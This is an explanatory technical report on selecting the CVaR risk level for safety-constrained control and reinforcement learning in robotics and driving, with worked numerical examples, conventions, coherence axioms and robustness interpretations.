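# Choosing a risk level for safe control: risk-neutral and risk-averse policies in robotics and driving

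## Expected cost, tail cost and the risk level

A robot or self-driving vehicle has to act without knowing exactly what its actions will do, because sensors are noisy, wheels slip, and nearby people move in ways nobody can forecast precisely. The same controller, started twice from the same place, can finish one run without incident and damage something in the next. To compare two controllers, we therefore have to summarize each one's range of outcomes as a single number, and how we summarize them affects which controller looks better.

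*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes three approaches. A risk-neutral designer considers the average outcome, a worst-case designer considers the most severe one, and a risk-averse designer falls between them, giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. The survey's example is a rescue robot in a collapsed building. If it plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path through the rubble, but if it plans for the average, it may go somewhere that ends the mission. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) make the same point about cars in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* Few passengers would be reassured by a car that avoids crashing on average, but a car designed only to avoid crashes would not drive at all.

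Much of the work between minimizing expected cost and minimizing worst-case cost uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, where $\alpha$ is the risk level. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, only the very worst outcomes count.

### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step $t$ the controller observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and two numbers result: a reward $r_t$, which measures progress on the task, and a cost $c_t$, which measures harm or rule-breaking. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the controller picks an action from what it observes, and it may pick at random with fixed probabilities. A run, or episode, ends at a terminal state or a time limit. Its totals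 are

$$R = \sum_t r_t, \qquad C = \sum_t c_t .$$

Both totals are random because the starting state, the world's response and sometimes the policy are random. Choosing a policy fixes the distribution of $C$ but not the cost of any particular run.

A designer could subtract harm from reward and work with one number, but would then have to decide in advance how much progress is worth how much harm. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, give the difficulty of striking that balance as the reason for keeping the two apart. With a separate cost, the designer states a limit $d$ and asks for the best policy that respects it:

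$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d .$$

The meaning of the limit $d$ depends on how the cost is defined. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, a limit far below 1 requires the controller to avoid unsafe steps in almost every run, whereas a limit of 25 over a run of 1,000 steps allows 25 unsafe steps on average.

This section focuses more on the constraint than on the reward. The constraint's left-hand side, $\mathbb{E}[C]$, is one summary of the cost distribution. A risk-averse designer replaces it with another and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged.

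### How an average can mislead

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A run lasts two steps. At each step the controller either moves, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays put, which brings neither. The limit on total cost is 1.95. They argue that the usual training method arrives at a policy that moves with probability of about 0.9 at each step. The expected total cost of that policy is $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$, or 1.9 once the first move has been made, so it satisfies the constraint on expected cost. But the policy moves twice in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of runs, and each of those runs has a total cost of 2, which is over the limit.

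The cost in that example exceeds the limit only slightly, 2 against 1.95, so the example shows how often a limit can be exceeded but not by how much. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a large excess, in which a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

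Trained controllers behave like this, at least in simulation. On a navigation task with dense hazards, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 20 under the same limit of 25, while the worst tenth of runs averaged 204. The exact tail figure is unreliable, because it comes from only ten runs out of a hundred for each of three trained policies and varied a good deal between them. Still, the gap between the mean and the tail is too large to be explained by sampling noise.

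### VaR and CVaR

The tools for describing a tail came to robotics from finance, where banks need to know how much they might lose on a bad day. Value at risk, or VaR, is the cost at which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes begins:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(C > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

CVaR averages the costs from that point outwards. With $F_C^{-1}(u)$ for the cost that a share $u$ of runs does not exceed,

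$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

Ten runs are enough to see how it works. Let eight of them cost 0, one cost 4 and one cost 16.

| $\alpha$ | Runs in the average | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | – | 2 |
| 0.5 | 16, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 16, 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 16 and half of the 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The same policy on the same ten runs scores anywhere from 2 to 16, depending on the risk level. With a cost limit of 5, it would pass at $\alpha = 0.5$ and fail at $\alpha = 0.2$. A complete requirement must therefore state both the cost limit and the risk level.

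In the VaR column, the value at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 0 because the boundary falls exactly between a run that costs 0 and the run that costs 4, and the definition takes the lower value. Many papers write CVaR in a shorter form, as the mean of all costs at or above VaR. The two forms agree for a smooth distribution, but not here. Every run costs at least 0, so the short form returns the plain mean, 2, when the correct answer is 10. This can happen in practice because robot costs are often counts of violations with many zeros. The integral avoids this error because it always averages exactly a share $\alpha$ of the probability, splitting a run if necessary.

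A third form goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. In the notation used here it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{z}\left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\, 0)\big]\right\}.$$

For any threshold $z$, we can average the amount by which the runs' costs exceed it, counting runs below it as zero, then divide by $\alpha$ and add $z$. CVaR is the smallest result over all choices of $z$. With $z = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, only the run costing 16 exceeds the threshold, by 12. The average excess over ten runs is 1.2, dividing by 0.2 gives 6, and $4 + 6 = 10$, as in the table. This method is practical because the expression is convex in $z$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and because it doesn't require finding VaR first.

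In the two-step example, a CVaR constraint makes the permitted rate of violations depend on $\alpha$. Suppose a policy always moves once and then moves again with probability $q$. It costs 2 in a fraction $q$ of runs and 1 in the rest, so for $q$ up to $\alpha$ its CVaR is $1 + q/\alpha$. Keeping this within the limit of 1.95 requires $q \le 0.95\alpha$. The controller may therefore exceed the limit in up to 95% of runs at $\alpha = 1$, 47.5% at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 9.5% at $\alpha = 0.1$.

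### Two conventions for the level

Some papers use the level for the fraction of bad outcomes included in the average, as here, while others use it for the fraction left out. Rockafellar and Uryasev use the second convention, with levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and it is still used in robotics. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines CVaR at level $\alpha$ as the expected cost in the worst $1 - \alpha$ of episodes. For the ten runs above, "CVaR at 0.9" is about 2.2 under the first convention and 16 under the second. A designer who takes a setting of 0.9 from a paper that uses the second convention and applies it under the first will get a nearly risk-neutral controller and believe it to be a cautious one.

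Readers can't tell from the letter alone whether a risk level means the tail fraction or the part left out. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses $\epsilon$ for the tail fraction, and Akella and colleagues use $\beta$, which Rockafellar and Uryasev use for the part left out. A paper's wording can also contradict its formula. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) divides by $1 - \alpha$, which makes $\alpha$ the part left out, but describes the result as an average over the worst $\alpha$-fraction. Majumdar and Pavone have the reverse mismatch. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas in both conventions within a few lines of each other.

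The safest check is to find the level at which CVaR equals the mean. The level is the tail fraction if that value is 1, and the part left out if it is 0. The denominator of the formula usually settles it, since division by $\alpha$ goes with the tail fraction and division by $1 - \alpha$ with its complement. The sign of the variable can also mislead. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) defines VaR almost symbol for symbol as Chow and colleagues do, but its variable is a payoff, so the bad outcomes lie at the low end and $\alpha$ is the tail fraction.

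### Risk in the objective or in the constraint

The level can enter the decision problem in two places. A designer can put it in the objective, and ask for the policy with the best average return over its worst runs:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R),$$

where the tail is now the low end of the return. Or the designer can leave the objective risk-neutral and put the level in the constraint:

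$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d .$$

Yang and colleagues use the constrained form, as does most recent work on safe reinforcement learning (training controllers by trial and error under safety limits). Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio example from finance swaps the objective and the constraint, minimising the tail loss while requiring a minimum expected return.

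The same $\alpha$ can lead to different behaviour in the two places. Suppose policy A earns a reward of 10 in every run and has the ten-run cost pattern from the table, while policy B earns 9 and has a cost of 3 in every run. If $\alpha$ applies to reward alone, A is preferred at every level because harm isn't part of the comparison. If the designer subtracts cost from reward first, A's tail return is $10 - 2/\alpha$ for levels down to 0.2 and B's is 6, so B is preferred once $\alpha$ drops below 0.5. If each unit of harm counts double, the switch happens at about 0.57. In the constrained problem with $d = 5$, A is admissible until $\alpha$ falls below 0.4, regardless of how much reward a unit of harm is considered to be worth.

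The effect of a risk level depends on the weight given to harm if the level is in the objective, and on the limit $d$ if it is in the constraint. In the constrained form, changing $\alpha$ may have no effect while the limit does not bind, as between 1 and 0.4 in this example. If $\alpha$ and $d$ are both strict enough, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint, whereas a risk-averse objective still ranks the available policies. For safety work, the constraint is usually the more natural place for the risk level, since safety requirements tend to be stated as limits the machine must not exceed.

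### Why CVaR and not variance or VaR

There are older ways to penalise risk. A common one in robotics is to add a multiple of the variance to the mean cost. Majumdar and Pavone show what can go wrong with two controllers and four equally likely disturbances:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of controller 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost of controller 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Controller 1 is never worse than controller 2 and is better in one outcome. Yet its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for controller 2, so a robot that minimises this sum picks controller 2. Controller 1's good outcome widens its spread, and variance penalises spread in either direction. CVaR cannot rank the worse controller first at any level. It is lower for controller 1 when $\alpha > 0.75$ and equal for the two when $\alpha \le 0.75$.

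Their second table is aimed at VaR:

| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of controller 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of controller 2 | 1 | 1.99 | $10^{10}$ |

At $\alpha = 0.3$, the VaR is 2 for controller 1 and 1.99 for controller 2, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses controller 2, despite its one-in-five chance of catastrophe. VaR is the cost at which the tail starts, and it doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond that point are. CVaR at the same level is about 2.7 for controller 1 and several billion for controller 2.

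Behind these examples stands a list of properties that a sensible risk measure should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four for finance, and Majumdar and Pavone argue for six in robotics. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit large enough to cover whatever the robot may cost. The size of the deposit is the risk, and in plain words the six axioms are:

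- If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large (monotonicity).
- A certain extra fee raises the deposit by exactly that fee (translation invariance).
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit, as a change of currency would (positive homogeneity).
- Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits (subadditivity).
- If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum, because neither offsets the other (comonotone additivity).
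- Two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit, whatever events cause the costs (law invariance).

The first four are the coherence properties. CVaR satisfies all six axioms. Mean plus variance satisfies only translation invariance and law invariance. Majumdar and Pavone's table lists only law invariance for it, but adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged. VaR fails subadditivity. For example, if two robots each have an independent 4% chance of a crash costing 100, then at $\alpha = 0.05$ each has a VaR of 0, because a crash is rarer than 5%. The chance that at least one of them crashes is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. Their CVaRs are 80 each and about 103 together, which is below the sum of 160, as subadditivity requires.

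A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, which caps the probability that cost exceeds some threshold, and engineers find such caps easy to state. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints when the harm either happens or doesn't, such as touching an obstacle, because it then doesn't matter that VaR ignores severity. Since CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ guarantees that cost exceeds $d$ with probability at most $\alpha$, but it may rule out policies that the probability cap alone would allow. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) constrains VaR directly and presents CVaR as a conservative substitute. For costs that vary in severity, the second table seems to justify the extra caution of CVaR.

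Majumdar and Pavone doubt that two of the axioms, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, mean much for low-level control. A humanoid that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do one without the other, so it is unclear what "separate deposits" for the two tasks would mean. All six axioms apply to a single random total. Time consistency, which is whether judgements made at different moments of one run agree, is a separate matter.

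The six axioms also leave the risk level open. The expected cost, the worst case and CVaR at every level between them satisfy all six. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that any measure satisfying the axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Someone who accepts every axiom therefore has good reason to use CVaR, but the axioms don't help them choose between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

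## What a given risk level demands of a controller

At a risk level of 0.1, CVaR is the mean cost of the worst tenth of runs. How hard the resulting requirement is to meet depends on the shape of the cost distribution. CVaR may be slightly above the overall mean cost for one controller and ten times the mean for another.

### Bell-shaped and heavy-tailed costs

Suppose the total cost follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\varphi$ be the density of the standard normal distribution, and let $z$ be the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The slope of $\varphi$ at $x$ is $-x\varphi(x)$, so the integral of $x\varphi(x)$ from $z$ upwards is simply $\varphi(z)$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the average over the worst fraction, and rescaling gives

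$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mu + k\,\sigma, \qquad k = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\alpha}.$$

Yang and colleagues base their training method on this formula. They estimate the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of future cost separately and constrain $\mu + k\sigma$, whereas a risk-neutral method would constrain only $\mu$. At $\alpha = 1$, $k$ is 0 and the two constraints are the same.

With a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, a risk-neutral constraint allows a mean cost of up to 25. This maximum falls to 21.0 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 16.2 at 0.1, and 11.7 at 0.01. The controller can also meet the limit by reducing the standard deviation, since each unit of reduction raises the allowed mean cost by $k$ units.

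Other distributions have different multipliers. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives closed formulas for about a dozen. The paper defines the level as the fraction of outcomes left out of the average, whereas $\alpha$ here is the fraction included. In this report's convention, CVaR is $\mu(1 - \ln\alpha)$ for an exponential cost and $\mu\,\alpha^{-1/a}$ for a Pareto cost, where a larger $a$ means a thinner tail. With $a = 3$, doubling a high threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by eight. The table expresses each formula as a number of standard deviations above the mean.

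| $\alpha$ | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, $a = 3$ | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 6.31 | 9.95 |

The last column holds for any distribution. If the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs averages $k\sigma$ above the mean, the other runs must average $\alpha k\sigma/(1-\alpha)$ below it. Those two gaps alone contribute $k^2\sigma^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to the variance. Since this cannot exceed the total variance $\sigma^2$, $k$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$.

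As the level falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the normal multiplier grows by half, while the Pareto multiplier more than triples. At 0.001 they are 3.4 and 15.6. A designer who assumes a normal distribution will therefore underestimate the tail of a heavy-tailed cost at strict levels. At mild levels the designer will overestimate it, because much of a heavy-tailed distribution's spread comes from a few extreme runs and the rest lie close together. The ten runs of the previous section, with eight costs of 0, one of 4 and one of 16, show both errors. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is about 4.8. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the normal formula gives 5.8, but the true CVaR is 4. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it gives 10.5, but the true CVaR is 16.

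The assumed shape of the cost distribution can also change which controller looks better. Suppose controller A has a mean cost of 18 and a standard deviation of 3, and controller B has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 6. A has the lower CVaR when $k$ exceeds 1, which happens below $\alpha \approx 0.38$ for normal costs and below about 0.25 for the Pareto shape. At $\alpha = 0.3$, A is therefore better if costs are normal and B is better if they follow the Pareto shape, but few designers can check which assumption about the tail is right.

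Norton and colleagues found the same dependence in financial portfolios, and a way to avoid it. They fix the threshold and find the level at which CVaR equals it, which they call the buffered probability of exceedance. The portfolio that minimises this probability is the same for normal, logistic, Laplace, Student-t and several other distributions. In the controller example with a limit of 25, A meets the limit if $k$ is at most 2.33, and B if $k$ is at most 1.67. A therefore meets it down to a stricter level than B whenever both costs have the same shape. For normal costs, the levels are about 0.025 for A and 0.12 for B. If the cost limit is firmer than the risk level, it makes sense to compare controllers by the lowest level at which each one meets the limit.

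### Costs that are usually zero

The safety costs of robots often look nothing like a bell curve, because most runs cost nothing and a few cost a lot. Suppose cost is never negative and is above zero in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The worst fraction $\alpha$ then contains every costly run, and zeros fill whatever room is left. The total cost of the tail equals the total cost of all runs, so

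$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d \iff \mathbb{E}[C]\le \alpha d .$$

In this case the tail constraint is an expected-cost constraint with a smaller limit. In the ten-run example, two runs have a nonzero cost and the mean is 2, so CVaR is $2/0.5 = 4$ at a level of 0.5 and $2/0.2 = 10$ at 0.2. At 0.1 the tail includes only one of those two runs, so CVaR is 16, below the 20 that the formula would give.

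For non-negative costs, CVaR is at most $\mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves this and shows that CVaR reaches the bound when the cost is zero except in a fraction $\alpha$ of runs, and equal in all of those. The paper uses this to show that a limit on mean cost constrains the tail only weakly, since a limit of 25 on the mean allows a CVaR of up to 250 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Designers can also use the bound to keep CVaR within a limit by constraining only the mean. At the same $\alpha$, a mean cost of at most 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25, so ordinary risk-neutral training is enough if the mean is held to a tenth of the CVaR limit. This may be stricter than necessary if many runs have moderate costs.

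When harm is rarer than $\alpha$, the constraint depends only on the product of the level $\alpha$ and the limit $d$. For example, a level of 0.1 with a limit of 10 is the same constraint as a level of 0.05 with a limit of 20. If a crash has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the permitted crash rate is $\alpha d$ for any limit below 1.

When harm is this rare, CVaR ranks policies exactly as expected cost does, so the risk level adds no aversion to severe accidents. Suppose one vehicle has an accident costing 100 in 1% of runs, and another has an accident costing 1,000 in 0.09% of runs. Their expected costs are 1 and 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.05$ their CVaRs are 20 and 18, so the vehicle with the severe accidents still ranks as better. The order reverses only below a level of 0.009, where the tail excludes most of the harmless runs. A designer who chooses 0.05 to penalise catastrophes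 should first check that costly runs are more common than one in twenty.

### Protection against a wrong model

So far the cost distribution has been taken as known. In practice it comes from a simulator or a fitted model, and a second way to read CVaR concerns errors in that model. As Majumdar and Pavone explain, every coherent risk measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR the set is easy to describe. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, write it as

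$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi\, C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1 .$$

Here $\xi$ is a weight that multiplies the probability of each outcome. An imaginary adversary picks the weights to maximize the expected cost, but cannot multiply any probability by more than $1/\alpha$. The adversary does best by applying the full factor to the costliest outcomes until the probabilities add up to 1. The worst fraction $\alpha$ then has all the probability, so the expected cost is the average over that fraction. In the ten-run example at $\alpha = 0.2$, each run's probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The adversary puts 0.5 on the cost of 16 and 0.5 on the cost of 4, which gives 10, as before.

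If CVaR at level 0.1 is within the limit under the model, the true expected cost is therefore also within the limit, provided that no outcome is more than ten times as likely as the model predicts. This guarantee covers only expected cost. A designer who also wants to limit the true tail cost needs a stricter level, equal to the desired tail level times the level that would protect expected cost alone. For example, if outcomes may be up to twice as likely as the model predicts, keeping the true CVaR at 0.2 within the limit requires a level of $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ under the model.

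Chow and colleagues prove that, over a run of many steps, CVaR at $\alpha$ equals the worst expected cost when the adversary may rescale the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the factors along any path multiply to at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this limit is 10, so over ten steps, equal factors could each be about 1.26. How much model error the limit covers depends on how harm occurs. If one skid ends the run and the model puts the chance of a skid at half its true value, no path needs a combined factor above 2, however long the run is. If harm requires four separate wheel slips and the model halves the chance of each, the combined factor can approach $2^4 = 16$, which exceeds the limit.

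Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, a collision cost 40 and ended the run, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. They computed a risk-neutral policy ($\alpha = 1$) and a risk-averse policy ($\alpha = 0.11$) on the original map, then ran both on 20 maps in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of having shifted by one cell. The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of 400 runs, and the risk-averse policy failed in 5.

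The safer policy travelled about a fifth further on successful runs. The average cost of these runs rose only from 18.1 to 18.9, but each step counts for 5% less than the one before, so the figures correspond to routes of roughly 46 and 56 steps. The extra distance is still modest for so large a drop in collisions, though the result comes from a single terrain.

The experiment also goes beyond the theorem's guarantee. Moving an obstacle makes a collision possible in a cell where the original map gave it zero probability, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The cautious policy probably coped because it kept further from obstacles, which helps against either kind of error.

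The most important gap in this protection is outcomes that have zero probability in the model. If a simulator never produces black ice, or a child running out from behind a parked van, CVaR doesn't account for it at any level. The protection also fails when the model's probability for an event is too low by more than the allowed factor, as when a fault modeled at once in a million runs occurs once in a thousand. Reweighting doesn't change the costs either, so if the model gives a serious injury the cost of a scratch, that error remains at every level.

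Some methods address these gaps with a different set of distributions. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the differences between a simplified vehicle model's predictions and sensor measurements. Its controller considers every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of those samples, where distance depends on how much probability has to move and how far. Some of these distributions include errors somewhat larger than any in the sample, which reweighting cannot produce. On a one-fifth-scale vehicle, the controller avoided obstacles that it could not avoid without this safeguard. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) keeps CVaR as the objective, adds a set of possible transition models, and minimises the highest CVaR over that set.

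Some evidence suggests that constraining the tail also helps with faulty sensors. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove bounds on how much return a policy can lose when either the transitions or the observations are disturbed. Both bounds grow with the gap in expected return between the best and the worst state. Raising the worst state's value directly could make the policy too pessimistic, so they constrain the CVaR of the return instead. On simulated locomotion tasks, their policies withstood both kinds of disturbance better than policies trained with the standard methods they tested. Replacing the gap with CVaR is a relaxation that carries no guarantee, so the support for it comes from the experiments.

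### From a tail average to a probability of violation

Suppose a robot must, with high probability, keep a metre away from pedestrians. Let the violation margin $m$ be the required distance minus the actual distance, so that $m$ is positive when the robot is too close. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(m) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(m) \le 0 \iff \mathbb{P}(m > 0) \le \alpha .$$

The first step holds because CVaR is never smaller than VaR. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this chain, with the sign of the margin reversed, to turn a limit on CVaR into a cap on the probability of a collision.

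For this to work as intended, the margin has to be negative when the robot is safe. If the designer records only violations and counts every safe distance as 0, a CVaR limit of zero forbids all violations at any risk level. With a signed margin, safe runs in the tail offset violations. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a robot that comes 10 cm too close in 5% of runs, clears the minimum distance by 10 cm in another 5%, and clears it by more in the rest has a CVaR of exactly zero.

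A CVaR constraint is stricter than the cap on violation probability that it implies. Suppose the distance to a pedestrian has a normal error with a standard deviation of 20 cm. To keep the probability of coming within a metre at 10%, the robot must aim for a distance of 1.26 m. The CVaR constraint at level 0.1 requires 1.35 m, which lowers the probability of a violation to about 4%. At level 0.01, the two distances are 1.47 m and 1.53 m.

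The difference is larger for heavier tails. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* gives a bound for costs whose tail follows a generalised Pareto distribution, but the theorem uses the opposite convention for the risk level from the rest of the paper. Converted to the paper's usual convention, the bound limits the probability of exceeding $d$ to $\alpha/e$, or about $0.37\alpha$, if the tail is exponential, and to less if it is heavier. For the Pareto cost with $a = 3$, the limit is about $0.30\alpha$. Violations have a higher average cost when the tail is heavier, so the constraint allows fewer of them.

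Optimisation researchers mostly value CVaR as a convenient substitute for a cap on the probability of violation, because such a cap usually makes the set of acceptable decisions non-convex and hard to search. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes the CVaR constraint as the tightest convex constraint that still guarantees the cap, and finds that at small risk levels a single constant essentially determines how conservative it is. However, *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that the substitute is often overly conservative in practice, with significantly worse objective values than a formulation that counts violations using binary variables. Convexity also stops being an advantage when the policy is a neural network, because the training problem is already non-convex.

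*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) directly constrains the probability of an unsafe outcome, such as an accident. It argues that an insurer setting premiums needs CVaR, whereas a company developing self-driving cars needs a guarantee on the probability of an accident. This is reasonable if accidents are about equally bad, but a cap on probability doesn't account for how severe an accident is.

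The two constraints coincide when the controller plans with so few samples, $N$, that the risk level is at most $1/N$, as *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) proves. With 20 predicted paths for a pedestrian, any level of 0.05 or below makes the controller plan for the single worst path, so lowering the level from 0.05 to 0.01 has no effect. The guarantee also weakens, because a CVaR computed from samples can be lower than the true CVaR, as *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes.

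### Where behaviour switches

CVaR changes smoothly as the level falls, but behaviour often doesn't. Consider a robot with two routes. The shortcut costs 2, or 50 if something goes wrong, which happens with probability 0.02. The detour always costs 6. For levels of at least 0.02, the tail contains all the bad runs and fills up with runs that cost 2, so the shortcut has

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.02 \times 50 + (\alpha - 0.02)\times 2}{\alpha} = 2 + \frac{0.96}{\alpha}.$$

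Below 0.02, its CVaR is 50. The table compares a controller that minimises CVaR with one whose reward favours the shortcut and whose CVaR must not exceed 10.

| $\alpha$ | CVaR of shortcut | CVaR of detour | Minimiser takes | Constrained controller takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 6 | shortcut | shortcut |
| 0.5 | 3.92 | 6 | shortcut | shortcut |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 6 | detour | shortcut |
| 0.1 | 11.6 | 6 | detour | detour |
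| 0.01 | 50 | 6 | detour | detour |

The minimiser switches roads at $\alpha = 0.24$, where $2 + 0.96/\alpha = 6$. The constraint rules out the shortcut only below 0.12, where $2 + 0.96/\alpha$ exceeds 10. Lowering the level from 1 to 0.25 therefore has no effect on either controller, but lowering it further to 0.23 makes the minimiser take a different road. A designer who tries a few levels and sees no change could easily conclude that the setting doesn't matter.

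The switching points also depend on the accident probability $p$, which the designer may not know exactly. They lie at $12p$ for the minimiser and $6p$ for the constrained controller, so if $p$ is really 0.03 they move to 0.36 and 0.18. This agrees with the robustness reading, since at $\alpha = 0.1$ the shortcut's CVaR of 11.6 equals its expected cost if accidents were ten times as common, with a probability of 0.2.

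Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, prove that such switching is the general pattern for a related measure, entropic risk. This measure takes the average of an exponential function of the return, and a parameter sets how strongly bad returns dominate that average. For decision problems with finitely many states, actions and steps, the best policy stays the same over intervals of this parameter and changes only at isolated breakpoints. In randomly generated problems, each breakpoint almost surely changes the action in just one state at one time step. If that state is a fork in the road, the change alters the whole route.

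A simpler argument covers CVaR, which their proof does not, when the controller chooses from a finite list of policies with finitely many possible costs. Each policy's CVaR, multiplied by $\alpha$, is a piecewise linear function of $\alpha$. Two such functions can swap order only finitely many times, so the CVaR-minimising choice again changes at only finitely many values of $\alpha$.

A constrained controller that can choose at random has more options. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it may take the shortcut in up to 45% of runs, because with a share $q$ of shortcuts the CVaR is $6 + 8.8q$. At 0.05 the permitted share is 23%. Even so, the permitted share drops abruptly from 100% to about 55% just below $\alpha = 0.12$. At 0.12, taking the shortcut in three runs out of four would give a CVaR of 11.5, more than the 10 for taking it every time, because detour runs replace lower-cost runs in the tail.

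Between switching points, the risk level may also not determine a single policy. Suppose two policies both cost 10 in the worst tenth of runs, but in the other runs one costs 8 and the other 3. At $\alpha = 0.1$ both have a CVaR of 10, so minimising CVaR does not favour the second policy. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) works through such a tie and proposes a second optimisation to break it. The planner first finds a policy with the lowest CVaR and notes its VaR. Then, whenever it can still guarantee that a run's total cost will not exceed that VaR, it chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost that preserve the guarantee. This keeps CVaR at its minimum and lowers the cost of ordinary runs.

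### When no policy meets the limit

If the limit in the route example is 5 instead of 10, the detour never qualifies, and the shortcut qualifies only when $\alpha$ is at least 0.32. Below that level, no policy meets the constraint, even one that chooses between the routes at random. The designer then has to raise $\alpha$ or the limit, or find a third route.

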